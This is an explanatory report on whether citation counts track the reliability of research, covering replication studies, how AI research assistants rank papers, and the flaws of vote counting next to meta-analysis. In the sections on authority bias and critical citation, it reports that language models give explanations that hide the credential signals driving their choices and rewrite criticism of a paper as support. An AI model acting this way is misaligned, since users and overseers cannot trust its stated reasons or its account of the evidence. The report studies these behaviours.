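Citation counts have a better record in computational fields. Among machine learning papers that Raff had tried to reproduce, those he could reproduce had more citations, as did those that shared their code. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports a similar pattern for computer models of living systems. Among papers from 2013 to 2020, those with models that others could reproduce had 3.4 more citations on average, or about 30 per cent more. The advantage was less certain when the sample included older papers.

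One likely reason is that people in these fields often cite a paper because they have used its method, and they soon find out if it doesn't work. Shared code could also explain the link, since it makes a paper easier both to reproduce and to build on. Either way, the result supports using citation counts to find a method that works. It gives less support for using them to answer a question such as whether a drug prevents heart attacks, because a doctor who cites a trial has not repeated it.

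The choice of papers in the replication studies favours sceptics who doubt that citations indicate reliability. The studies draw on leading journals, so they mostly compare famous papers with fairly famous ones, and they seldom test obscure papers. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that nearly 40 per cent of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations in their first three years, and only 1.3 per cent receive more than 50. If findings in almost uncited papers are much less reliable, these samples could not reveal it, although an AI research assistant searches through such papers too.

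*Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* treats citations as a sign of interest and states that they don't predict replicability. In its simulations, researchers are most likely to replicate findings whose citation rates fall in the top tenth. Used this way, a high count is a reason to check a finding before relying on it.

### The SCORE results

The newest large set of replications comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to test whether people or machines can judge the credibility of research. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Judged by the usual test, whether the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original, 49.3 per cent of the papers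 replicated (95 per cent confidence interval 43.8 to 54.7). The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Small replication samples can explain few of the failures, because the typical replication had a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

Tyner and colleagues also judged the same replications by twelve other criteria, and success rates ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. Any study that compares citations with replication depends on which criterion it uses, which is one more reason to distrust a small difference in citations between papers that "replicated" and papers that didn't.

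*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), a study for the SCORE programme, compared three kinds of repeatability with other possible indicators of credibility. The median correlation, ignoring direction, was 0.08, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation. The strongest was 0.55, so some indicators do much better than others. The median describes the indicators as a group, but studies that tested citation counts directly give little reason to expect them to be among the best.

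SCORE also provides evidence that a well-made paper does not necessarily report a true finding. Reanalysts who had the data from 143 papers obtained at least approximately the published result in 74 per cent of cases, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Replication with new data succeeded much less often. Abatayo and colleagues found only weak correlations (−0.23 to 0.30) between a claim's performance on different kinds of check.

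### After a finding fails

Citation counts could still follow expert opinion if papers stopped being cited once their findings failed. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that had failed a replication. They used the papers' earlier citation records to estimate the effect of the failure, which was a fall of 14 per cent, from 24.1 citations a year to 20.8. The shortfall grew over time.

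A drop of that size barely changes a paper's total citation count. If a paper collects 24 citations a year for ten years, fails a replication, and then collects 20.8 a year for five more, it ends with 344 citations instead of the 360 it would have had without the failure.

Some of the fall in citations may have nothing to do with the failed replication. Clark and colleagues studied only papers that failed to replicate, so they could not tell whether citations also fell for papers that replicated successfully. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy studied both. After the replications came out, yearly citations dropped below their earlier trend by about 9 for papers that failed and about 8 for papers that succeeded, a difference that could be due to chance. Researchers may tend to replicate papers at the height of their fame, when a decline is likely anyway.

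Clark and colleagues describe the earlier studies as small and inconclusive. Schafmeister and von Hippel each followed papers from the same psychology project and found that citations rose after a successful replication and fell after a failed one, but neither change was statistically significant. Hardwicke and colleagues traced five papers after a replication contradicted them, and found small declines in favourable citations and small increases in unfavourable ones.

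Few authors who cite a finding that failed to replicate mention the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy checked about 2,000 later papers that cited such a finding, and only 12 per cent acknowledged the failure or noted that the evidence was mixed. In von Hippel's study, 3 per cent of citations after a failure were critical. If the true share of such citations is between 3 and 12 per cent, uncritical citations in Clark and colleagues' sample fell by about 16 to 24 per cent. That is a larger drop than in the total count, but at least three-quarters of them remained.

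Some of these authors probably never heard about the replication. FORRT, a group that promotes replication, describes in *Making Replications Count* its free plug-in for the reference manager Zotero, which flags papers with known replications and shows how they turned out. Others may know about the criticism and reject it. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer found 56 comments on earlier papers in the *American Economic Review* between 2010 and 2020, and the original authors replied to 37 of them. They studied whether comments changed the citations of the original papers, assuming that citations reflect what researchers believe, which is in doubt here.

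Retraction has a clearer effect on citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy cite a 2013 study by Lu and colleagues, who found that papers received significantly fewer citations after retraction. But when Bar-Ilan and Halevi read citations made after retraction, they found that most were approving.

In 2005 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis examined 49 clinical studies with more than 1,000 citations each, 45 of which claimed that a treatment worked. Later studies that were larger or better controlled contradicted seven of those claims, found weaker effects for another seven and supported 20. The other 11 had gone largely unchallenged. Later research contradicted or weakened five of the six claims from studies without random assignment, but only nine of the 39 from randomised trials. A matched group of less cited studies had a similar share of refuted results, so the very high citation counts did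 not indicate more reliable findings.

Many highly cited findings have not been properly retested. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* looked for replications of 89 highly cited clinical studies and found suitable ones for only 24.

### What experts believe

A few of these studies came close to measuring expert opinion. In 2007 Athina Tatsioni, Ioannidis and a colleague read articles that cited two famous 1993 studies linking vitamin E supplements to a lower risk of heart disease. A large randomised trial found no such benefit in 2000, but half of the articles that cited the 1993 studies in 2005 still favoured the claim. The team had to read the articles to learn this, because a citation count includes supporters and critics alike.

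The betting markets in the replication projects also measured expert opinion directly. Before the new experiments ran, experts traded contracts that paid out if a study replicated, so a contract's price was roughly the chance that traders gave the study of replicating. Prices predicted the results well. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared them with citations and found that papers the experts gave lower odds of replicating had more citations (p = 0.007). This held after they controlled for the original study's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect.

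This analysis uses the same 80 papers and the same kind of regression as their headline result, so it deserves similar caution. In the blog essay *What's Wrong with Social Science and How to Fix It*, a writer who had read 2,578 papers also informally compared citations per year with the market's estimate of a paper's chance of replicating. The correlation was −0.05, which is practically zero. By either figure, citations are a poor guide to which findings experts expect to hold up.

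Expert judgement helps predict which findings will replicate. In SCORE, two methods of collecting human forecasts got 76 and 78 per cent of replication outcomes right, according to the Center for Open Science, while three automated methods that the programme developed were not consistently accurate. If the forecasters were equally good at spotting successes and failures, a prediction of success multiplies the odds of replication by about 3, compared with 1.17 for a tenfold increase in citations.

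Language models may be able to recover some of this knowledge. Brown (2026) interviewed Brian Nosek, director of the Center for Open Science, for *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust in Science*. Nosek said that AI systems did terribly in the first round of an open competition on the SCORE data but came close to the human forecasters in the second.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that researchers cite findings they would bet against because editors and reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results, but they can't test this with their data. A reader's comment on Gelman's post explains it more simply, without assuming that standards change. Startling results are more likely to be flukes, and they also attract more attention. Dougherty and Horne found some support for the first point among 100 psychology studies, where findings that researchers rated as more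 surprising were less likely to replicate, although the Bayes factor was inconclusive. Researchers may also cite weak findings more readily than they bet on them because a citation commits them to little, while a bad bet loses them money.

A prediction market price is an imperfect measure of consensus. A price of 50 per cent could mean that every trader is unsure, or that half are confident the study will replicate and half are confident it won't. Traders may also believe an effect is real but expect a particular experiment to miss it. The claims also came from individual experiments, whereas people usually speak of a scientific consensus when many studies bear on a question.

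Lamers and colleagues came closer to testing whether citation counts separate contested claims from uncontested ones, and they found almost no difference in later citations. Their method missed much disagreement, so some papers in the comparison group were probably also disputed, which would narrow any gap. But if disputes had a large effect on citations, some of it should still have shown up among more than 100,000 papers.

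## How AI research assistants use citation counts

To answer a question, an AI research assistant retrieves candidate papers, ranks them, selects a few, and has a language model write an answer from those. Citation counts can affect all four steps. Some companies deliberately include them in the ranking. They also have an indirect influence, because the language model learned from text that mentions famous papers far more often than obscure ones.

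### Retrieving, ranking and selecting papers

The search tool Consensus ranks papers partly by citation count, as Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, explained in November 2025 in *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries*. It first runs two searches, one for the user's keywords and one for papers with a similar meaning. It then re-ranks the top 1,500 results by how well they match the question and how strong the research looks based on citation count, date, and the journal's reputation and impact. A final re-ranking selects the top 20.

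Consensus's Deep mode keeps more papers but still discards most of what it finds. In one search that Tay ran, 20 queries returned 1,004 results, and following citations added another 43. The tool removed 333 duplicates and papers without abstracts, then 141 papers of low relevance, and chose 50 of the remaining 573. The other 523 passed the relevance check but had no effect on the answer. In *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*, Tay objects that users can't see how the tool chooses the final 50, and that the paper ranked 51st might be crucial.

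Tay also asks whether Consensus normalises its citation counts for field and document type, and worries that older papers with positive results often have more citations than the newer papers that refute them. A preference for recent papers has the opposite effect, and which effect is stronger depends on how the tool weights citations and recency.

How much citations affect a ranking also depends on the scale used for the counts. If a tool used raw counts, Gautret's hydroxychloroquine paper, with 3,452 citations in the Scopus survey, would have a citation score 345 times that of a paper with ten. On a logarithmic scale, its score would be about 3.5 times as high, and a modest difference in relevance could outweigh that.

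Keenious, a tool that recommends research articles, ranks papers higher for both raw and normalised citation counts, according to its undated help page. Recent papers get a small boost that fades with age, and papers in journals listed in a Norwegian national index also get a small boost. In an older version of the page, Keenious cautioned that authors may cite an article often, "but not necessarily for their academic merit".

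Semantic Scholar, a free database that Consensus and many other assistants draw on, gives users more choice in how results are ranked. Its undated FAQ entry, *How are documents ranked?*, describes a relevance function that weighs aspects of the query and details of each paper. Users can instead sort by citation count, most influential papers or date.

Other tools use citations to find candidate papers. ResearchRabbit asks the user for one or more starting articles and looks for papers connected to them, usually because one cites the other. It can also find papers that cite the same work as a starting article, or that are cited by the same paper. A new, uncited paper can still turn up if it cites a starting article. But a highly cited paper has many more links, so many more starting articles lead to it.

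Labels on the results can also affect how readers interpret citation counts. In March 2024, Scopus AI listed the most cited relevant papers under the heading "Foundational papers", as HKUST Library's *Trust in AI* reported. A reader could easily take that heading as a judgement of the papers' importance to the field, though the list was only sorted by citations. Consensus uses more careful labels, tagging some papers "Highly Cited" or "Very Highly Cited". The University of Virginia Library notes that the tag comes with an explanation that these results are not necessarily more valid than those of other papers. People who read only the written answer don't see this explanation, even though citation counts have already influenced which papers appear there.

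### Which papers models remember

A language model can also suggest papers from memory. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper. Among the references that matched real papers, accuracy tended to rise with the paper's citation count (a correlation of 0.75, using the logarithm of the count). Above about 1,200 citations, the model reproduced references almost word for word.

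The likely reason is that much-cited papers appear often in the model's training text. Deleting every suggested reference that can't be matched to a real paper is a sensible precaution, but the study suggests that it would remove more of the obscure references and leave a list weighted further toward well-known papers. The study is small and covers only one model.

Models writing reference lists also seem to exaggerate human citation habits. Jiangen He's *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises large experiments by Algaba and colleagues, who found that the models strongly favour highly cited papers, prestigious journals and conferences, and shorter titles.

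*Citing Less Critically* compares the papers that models and people cite in the same passages. The researchers took 1,746 papers from the 2025 conferences on language processing, hid each sentence that contained a citation, and asked six models to write a replacement and choose the same number of real papers to cite. The models chose papers that were 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as the human authors' choices. The gap was widest for citations that supported a claim. It was much smaller for citations that disputed one, and two models chose less-cited papers than people did in those cases.

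These ratios may overstate the preference. The researchers matched 87 per cent of the human authors' references to a publication database but only 40 to 82 per cent of the models', depending on the model, and excluded the rest. If models recall famous papers more accurately, as GPT-4.1 did in Niimi's test, references to obscure papers would have been overrepresented among those excluded.

In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis that models favour highly cited papers and seem to have found the opposite. They asked three models to recommend 50 papers in each of four areas, such as machine learning and language processing, and compared the suggestions with a list of papers treated as the important ones. The recommended papers had fewer citations on average, and Tian and colleagues rejected the hypothesis. However, the abstract states that models do tend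 to recommend papers with more citations.

Most of the conflict comes from what the models were compared with. Tian and colleagues had compiled the list of important papers partly by sorting on citation count, so almost any other list would look less cited beside it. They also treated any recommended paper with fewer than 100 citations as false, so every recommendation they counted was well cited by ordinary standards. The models were also inaccurate, since at most a fifth of any model's suggestions were on the list. The study shows that models don't simply return a field's most cited papers, but it doesn't establish that citation counts have no effect on what they recommend.

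### Same abstracts, different credentials

In most of these studies, famous papers may also be better or more relevant. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues separated fame from quality and relevance in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (September 2026) by showing models the same titles and abstracts with different venues, authors and citation counts.

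Researchers wrote 250 questions on 25 topics in computer science and paired each with ten papers. They asked eight models to recommend the one paper that best addressed each question. Five were small models that anyone can download, and three were leading commercial models at the time: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models saw each set of papers in three versions. The first gave the papers' true details. The second swapped the details of well-credentialled and poorly credentialled papers. The third gave a middling paper an inflated record, with three to five times its real citation count, an elite institution and a top conference or journal.

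One question was about product reviews with conflicting opinions. One paper had 767 citations and came from a leading conference, and another had 60 citations and came from a minor outlet. Their details were swapped, except for the titles and abstracts.

After such swaps, 39.2 per cent of recommendations changed. The rate was 22.4 per cent for GPT-5.4, 24.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 26.9 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 63.2 per cent for Llama 3.1, the highest rate among the small models. Inflating one paper's record changed 21.7 per cent of recommendations.

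Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because the models ran at their default settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt. The pattern of choices is better evidence that credentials mattered. The papers with the best true credentials were 30 per cent of the candidates but received 52.1 per cent of recommendations. After the swap, the same papers received 32.5 per cent, barely more than their share of the candidates. Random variation between runs can't easily explain such a fall, so the models' preference for these papers must have come in large part from their credentials, not from their titles and abstracts.

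After a swap, only 40.9 per cent of the changed recommendations went to a paper with better credentials than the model's first choice, so the models did not simply follow prestige. Papers with inflated records received 27.1 per cent of picks, slightly more than the 25.6 per cent expected by chance, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them less often than chance. Faking a paper's record to promote it to these two models would have gained nothing on average.

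#### How much of this is due to citations?

Jinadu and colleagues changed all the credentials together, so the 39.2 per cent can't be credited to citation counts alone. To estimate how much each kind of information matters, they ran a pilot with 15,000 trials on three small models and calculated relative weights that sum to 1:

| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Prestige of the journal or conference | 0.353 |
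| Median h-index of the authors | 0.292 |
| Highest h-index among the authors | 0.187 |
| The paper's own citation count | 0.137 |
| Prestige of the authors' institutions | 0.031 |

A paper's citation count has less than half the weight of the journal or conference where it appeared. But the h-index is also based on citations, because a researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Together, the three citation-based signals have a weight of about 0.62, well above the weight for journals and conferences. The commercial models were not included in the pilot and may weigh the signals differently.

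#### Telling a model to ignore prestige

Jinadu and colleagues also tried two instructions. In the mild one, they told the models to judge papers only on technical merit and relevance, and not to consider the authors' fame, institutions, h-indices or citation counts. In the strong one, headed "CRITICAL INSTRUCTION", they told the models to ignore all prestige signals, including where a paper had appeared, and to judge only from the abstract.

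| Instruction | Recommendations that changed after a swap | Explanations that mentioned prestige |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Mild | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Strong | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The mild instruction had a small overall effect that could be due to chance. It made all three commercial models more sensitive to the swap, raising GPT-5.4's rate from 21.2 to 26.0 per cent, for example. The increase was statistically significant for the three models combined, but not for any one of them. The strong instruction reduced the rate for all eight models. It was more emphatic and, unlike the mild one, named journals and conferences, the strongest signal in the pilot, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

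In the table, mentions of prestige fell by about three-quarters under the strong instruction, but the rate of changed recommendations fell by less than a third. Anyone who checks an assistant by reading its reasons could therefore miss the influence of credentials, because a model may justify its choice entirely by a paper's methods even when different credentials would have led it to choose another paper. Neither instruction did much to reduce the effect of inflated records. Jinadu and colleagues suggest changing how companies train or design the models. An assistant could also leave credentials out of the prompt when it asks a model to compare papers, but they did not test this.

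The experiment covers only computer science, where conferences have an unusually clear order of prestige. Each model answered a single question about ten papers it was given, and could not search or read beyond the abstracts. With full texts, the models would have had more evidence and might have relied less on credentials. No one judged how relevant the papers were, and if two papers answered a question equally well, choosing between them by credentials did little harm. The rate varied widely by topic, from 15.7 per cent for attention mechanisms, a component of language models, to 57.8 per cent for text summarisation.

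### Multiplying opinions by citations

Researchers sometimes build citation counts into an estimate of what a field believes. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) did this for high-temperature superconductivity. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, usually only when extremely cold. In ordinary superconductors, crystal vibrations pair up the electrons, a mechanism called electron-phonon coupling. Physicists have argued for decades about what pairs the electrons in materials that superconduct at higher temperatures.

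Cheng and colleagues began with 179,538 publications from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year, about 17,900 papers. They used GPT-5 mini to score how strongly each paper supported each of nine possible mechanisms, from 0 for "not relevant" to 5 for "fully supportive". This gave 5,446 papers that supported at least one mechanism to some degree. In part of their analysis, they then weighted each score:

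weighted score = Z × O × C × average of e^(−0.05 × (2026 − t))

Here O is the opinion score, C is the paper's citation count, and Z is a constant that puts the results on a common scale. The last part is a recency factor. For each technique a paper uses, t is the year scientists introduced it. A 2020 paper that relies on a method from 1986 gets a factor of e^(−2), or about 0.14, while one that relies on a method from 2006 gets about 0.37.

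Suppose one paper with 1,000 citations fully supports one mechanism, ten papers with 50 citations each fully support a rival, and all 11 use equally recent techniques. The first mechanism gets a weight of 1,000 and the second gets 10 × 50 = 500, so one paper provides two-thirds of the total weight. The ten papers would match the first paper's weight only if their techniques were about 14 years newer on average, since e^(0.05 × 14) is about 2.

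This is a reasonable way to measure which ideas have had the most attention. As a measure of consensus, though, it treats every citation as agreement, even one in a rebuttal. The rebuttal's own score can't count against a mechanism either, because the lowest score means only that the mechanism is not relevant, and there is no score for opposing it. Citations also determine both which papers are included and how much weight each gets, so the roughly 161,600 papers outside the top tenth have no effect on the result.

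Weighting changed the results in ways that are hard to interpret. For cuprates, the copper-based materials at the centre of the debate, it increased support for a mechanism based on waves in charge density. For elemental superconductors such as lead and mercury, it moved support away from electron-phonon coupling towards other mechanisms. Physicists think they understand elemental superconductors best, and electron-phonon coupling is the textbook explanation, so a measure of consensus should give a clear answer for them. Weighting made the answer less clear, although Cheng and colleagues take such shifts as a sign that it can reveal emerging reinterpretations.

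The scores were fairly stable. On a sample of 50 papers, rewording the prompts or abstracts made little difference, and switching models caused the largest disagreements. But stable scores can still differ from what physicists think. To check for this, Cheng and colleagues compared the patterns with established knowledge of the field, and many fitted. For example, papers that supported magnetic mechanisms tended to use neutron scattering, a standard way to study magnetism.

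They acknowledge most of these limits. They write that citation patterns do not necessarily reflect scientific truth, and that their method can't determine whether a citation is supportive, critical or only gives context. The method also doesn't fully separate a paper's findings from its authors' interpretations. They found complete agreement hard to reach even among themselves. They present the method as a way to organise a large literature and find unresolved questions, and it is better suited to that than to reporting what physicists have concluded.

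### Does this narrow what scientists read?

If assistants favour highly cited papers, and the researchers who use them cite what they are shown, those papers will gain citations and the assistants will favour them even more. This is a form of cumulative advantage in which assistants are a new step. The strength of the effect depends partly on whether different assistants recommend the same papers.

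In the authority experiment, two models given the same ten papers chose the same one 43.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. Pairs of the commercial models agreed more than 60 per cent of the time. Some agreement is a good sign, because some papers answer a question better than others. But it also means researchers who use different companies' models may get much the same reading list.

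When assistants do their own searches, their lists can differ much more. In March 2024, HKUST Library asked scite, Elicit, Consensus and Scopus AI whether sleeping less leads to weight gain. The four tools drew on largely different papers, though all included a fair number of highly cited ones. Elicit and Scopus AI cited a study with contradictory evidence that the other two missed. Each tool gave very similar results when asked again, so repeating the question in one tool did not reveal what the others had found. This was a small test with one question, and all the tools have changed since then.

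Relying on a model may also lead researchers to work from outside their own circle, though it is likely to be well-known work. *Citing Less Critically* found that human authors cited themselves or a direct co-author in 7 to 10 per cent of the citations it could trace, compared with 0.5 to 1.6 per cent for models.

The models' less critical tone can also turn criticism into support. When the human author's sentence disputed the cited work, the model's replacement supported the work it cited in 12.5 to 31.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The reverse happened in only 3.6 to 7.6 per cent. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search made essentially no difference, so better retrieval may not be enough to fix this, since an assistant could find a critical paper and still describe the criticised work too favourably.

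These studies measure what models choose and write, but not what scientists read and cite afterwards, so they make narrowing plausible without showing how large it is.

### Using counts to find papers

Citation counts are still useful to assistants. Well-cited papers usually introduce the main terms and positions in a debate, and in computational fields they are more likely to describe methods that work. Even a discredited paper may belong in the results if it is famous. Someone who asks about hydroxychloroquine has probably heard of Gautret's result, and a good answer should explain what was wrong with it.

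The research assistant Consensus lets users exclude papers below a minimum citation count, which risks skewing the evidence they see. In the beta amyloid literature that Greenberg mapped, a minimum of ten citations would probably have hidden most of the contrary evidence and kept the supporting papers.

Citation links are safer than citation counts for this purpose. A published rebuttal nearly always cites the paper it disputes, so an assistant that follows the citations to a famous paper can find its critics even if nobody has cited them yet. Consensus lets users do this by opening a paper's details and browsing the works that cite it. But if the assistant then sorts those works by citation count, the newest criticism will be at the bottom of the list.

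Southern Methodist University's guide *Get the most out of Consensus, an AI academic search tool* (2025) recommends using Consensus as "a discovery tool, not a decision-making tool". The same rule suits citation counts. An assistant can use them to decide which papers to look at first, as long as it also looks for less-cited papers and ignores a paper's popularity when judging what the evidence supports.

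## Counting papers and weighing evidence

An assistant that ignores citation counts still has to combine a set of findings into an answer. The simplest way is vote counting, which means counting how many studies fall on each side of a question, regardless of their size or quality. Its one clear advantage over counting citations is that it uses the papers' findings.

### The Consensus Meter

The search tool Consensus counts votes with a feature called the Consensus Meter. When a user asks a yes-or-no question, a language model labels each paper "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no", and the Meter displays the share of papers with each label. It covers only the papers the search selected, at most 50. For paywalled papers, the model usually has only the title and abstract.

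SMU Libraries in Singapore tried the Meter on the question of whether chess training improves children's academic performance. The Meter counted seven papers as "yes", two as "possibly", four as "mixed" and four as "no". "Yes" was the largest group, but none of its seven papers was a randomised trial, a systematic review or a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies' results). Tay points out that the more negative answers came mostly from papers of those stronger types. Users can see this in the details, which list the number of such studies under each label, but not in the headline percentages.

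The wording of the question matters too. When Tay asked whether certain personality traits influence career success, the Meter classified 16 of 17 papers as yes. Almost any link between any trait and any measure of success would count as a yes, so the 94 per cent majority is not very informative.

The same label can also cover very different results. LITFL's *AI for Academic Research*, a guide for doctors, warns that a "yes" paper may report an effect too small to matter to patients, while a "no" paper may have had too few patients to detect one. It recommends using the Meter to find out which studies disagree. Tay similarly treats it as a "conversation starter" rather than a miniature meta-analysis, and adds that the company doesn't recommend using it as a meta-analysis.

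Chance alone can produce a convincing majority in a sample this small. If a search drew 20 papers at random from an evenly divided literature, at least 12 would fall on the same side about half the time. The actual selection favours highly cited papers, which more often report positive results, so the Meter probably starts with too many "yes" papers.

### How a real effect loses the vote

Reading more papers would reduce the role of chance, but it can also make a count of statistically significant results less reliable, as the statisticians Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin showed in 1980. Many studies are too small to detect the effect in question, and a vote counter treats each failure to detect it as a vote against it.

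Suppose an effect is real and each study has a 30 per cent chance of detecting it. The chance that exactly k of n studies detect it is

C(n, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k studies from n. Adding this up for every k above half of n gives the chance that a majority detects the effect. It is about 5 per cent for ten studies and about 0.1 per cent for fifty.

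The most likely result with ten studies is three significant findings and seven non-significant ones. This result favours a real effect by a likelihood ratio of about 25, although it looks like clear evidence against one. If the effect did not exist, and each study had the usual 5 per cent chance of a false positive, three or more significant findings would turn up only about 1 per cent of the time. A test on the pooled data from the same ten studies would detect the effect more than 99 per cent of the time.

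Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, tells its reviewers not to count votes this way. In a chapter of its handbook, *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call vote counting based on statistical significance "unacceptable". The handbook does allow reviewers who cannot do a meta-analysis to count how many studies found an effect in each direction. In the example, each study has about a 92 per cent chance of pointing the right way, so about nine of the ten would do so. Such a count does not show how large the effect is, and it gives a study of 50 people the same weight as one of 5,000.

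New AI systems still use the method that Cochrane rejects. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a system that turns medical papers into recommendations for clinicians. For each hypothesis, it sorts the extracted claims into supportive, opposing and neutral, and scores agreement as the proportion that point the same way. It counts a finding of "no effect" as opposing. If each of the ten studies supplied one claim, the system would report 70 per cent agreement against an effect that exists. It separately identifies the strongest individual claims, but the agreement score still helps determine each recommendation's level of evidence.

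### Papers that are not independent

Vote counting also treats every paper as a separate piece of evidence. Citations in a cascade aren't independent of one another, and studies that share data and methods may not be either.

Statisticians can express the loss as an effective number of independent sources. Suppose n papers estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two papers have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

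σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n

For independent papers, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ² ÷ n. The number of independent papers that would give the same variance as the correlated ones is therefore

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Forty papers with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 40 ÷ 8.8, or about 4.5 independent ones. Publishing more of them hardly helps:

| Number of papers | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
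|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 13.6 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number of papers can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the papers' errors. If that correlation is 0.2, even a very long list of papers is never worth more than five independent ones. Agreeing because both are right does not make two papers dependent. Researchers can rarely measure ρ directly, so the formula is more useful for judging how much a long list of papers might be worth than for calculating an exact figure.

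Papers that analyse the same survey share whatever is unrepresentative about its participants, and papers from one laboratory share equipment, techniques and often samples. Suppose forty papers come from four laboratories, ten from each, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 within a laboratory and none between laboratories. Each laboratory's ten papers provide as much evidence as about 1.2 independent papers, so all forty provide as much as about 4.9. The supportive beta amyloid papers are an extreme case because they all came from one laboratory.

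Reviews create a less visible kind of dependence, because two reviews of the same question usually include many of the same studies. In 2014 Dawid Pieper and colleagues proposed a measure of this overlap called the corrected covered area:

(N − r) ÷ (r × c − r)

Here c is the number of reviews, r is the number of different studies they include, and N is the total number of inclusions, counting a study once for each review that includes it. The result is 0 if no study appears in more than one review, and 1 if every review includes every study. Suppose four reviews include ten trials each, with 20 different trials between them. The overlap is (40 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20), or 33 per cent. Pieper and colleagues regard anything above 15 per cent as very high. Four such reviews that reach the same conclusion should count for much less than four separate findings.

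A tool that counts papers can easily count a review and the trials inside it as separate votes. In *MetaSyn*, a test of automated meta-analysis, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) looked at 1,135 highly ranked search results that human reviewers had not used in their meta-analyses. About 15 per cent were reviews or other syntheses. Xie and colleagues also distinguish between a study and an article, because researchers may report one study in several articles.

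### Weighting by precision

A meta-analysis replaces each study's vote with an estimate of the effect's size and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Reviewers first set out which populations, treatments, comparisons and outcomes qualify. Then they extract the results of each eligible study and average them, giving more weight to more precise results.

In the simplest version, called the fixed-effect model, a study's weight is 1 divided by the variance of its estimate, and the pooled effect is the weighted average of the estimates. This model assumes that every study measures the same effect. The random-effects model allows the true effect to differ between studies, for example because the patients differ. It adds the variance of those true effects, written τ², to each study's own variance before calculating the weight.

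The extra term makes the weights more equal. In a Cochrane workshop example with five trials of organised inpatient rehabilitation, the most precise trial's share of the total weight falls from 39 per cent under the fixed-effect model to 34 per cent under the random-effects model, while the least precise trial's share rises from 9 to 11 per cent.

### The same vote in two different disputes

Suppose ten studies measure the effect of a treatment on a scale where 0 means no effect and 0.5 a moderate benefit. The first five are large and find effects of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, each with a standard error (the square root of the estimate's variance) of 0.1. All five estimates are statistically significant.

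In one version of the dispute, the other five studies are just as large but find effects of −0.10, −0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.10. In another version, they find the same benefits as the first five but are so small, with standard errors of 0.35, that none of their results is statistically significant. Counting votes by significance gives five studies for and five against in both versions.

To measure the conflict, statisticians calculate Q, the sum of each study's weight times the square of its distance from the pooled effect. If the studies differed only by chance, Q would be about one less than the number of studies, so about 9 here. I² is the share of Q in excess of that:

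I² = (Q − 9) ÷ Q

I² is set to 0 if Q is below 9. In the version with a real conflict, the pooled effect is 0.25, each weight is 1 ÷ 0.1² = 100, and Q is 67.5, so I² is 87 per cent. In the other version, Q is about 2.7, so I² is 0.

The next step is to estimate how much the true effects vary. In the real conflict, the ten estimates have a variance of 0.075. Chance accounts for 0.01 of this, which leaves a τ² of 0.065. The standard error of the pooled effect is the square root of 0.075 ÷ 10, or about 0.087, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average effect runs from 0.08 to 0.42. That looks like good news for the treatment. But the interval covers only the average, and a patient or doctor wants to know what the treatment would do in a new setting. The prediction interval answers that question:

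pooled effect ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the pooled effect, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of studies, about 2.31 for ten. The result is 0.25 ± 0.62.

| | Large studies that conflict | Large and small studies that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Significant and non-significant results | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Pooled effect | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| I² | 87% | 0% |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 0.08 to 0.42 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
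| 95% prediction interval for a new study's true effect | −0.37 to 0.87 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

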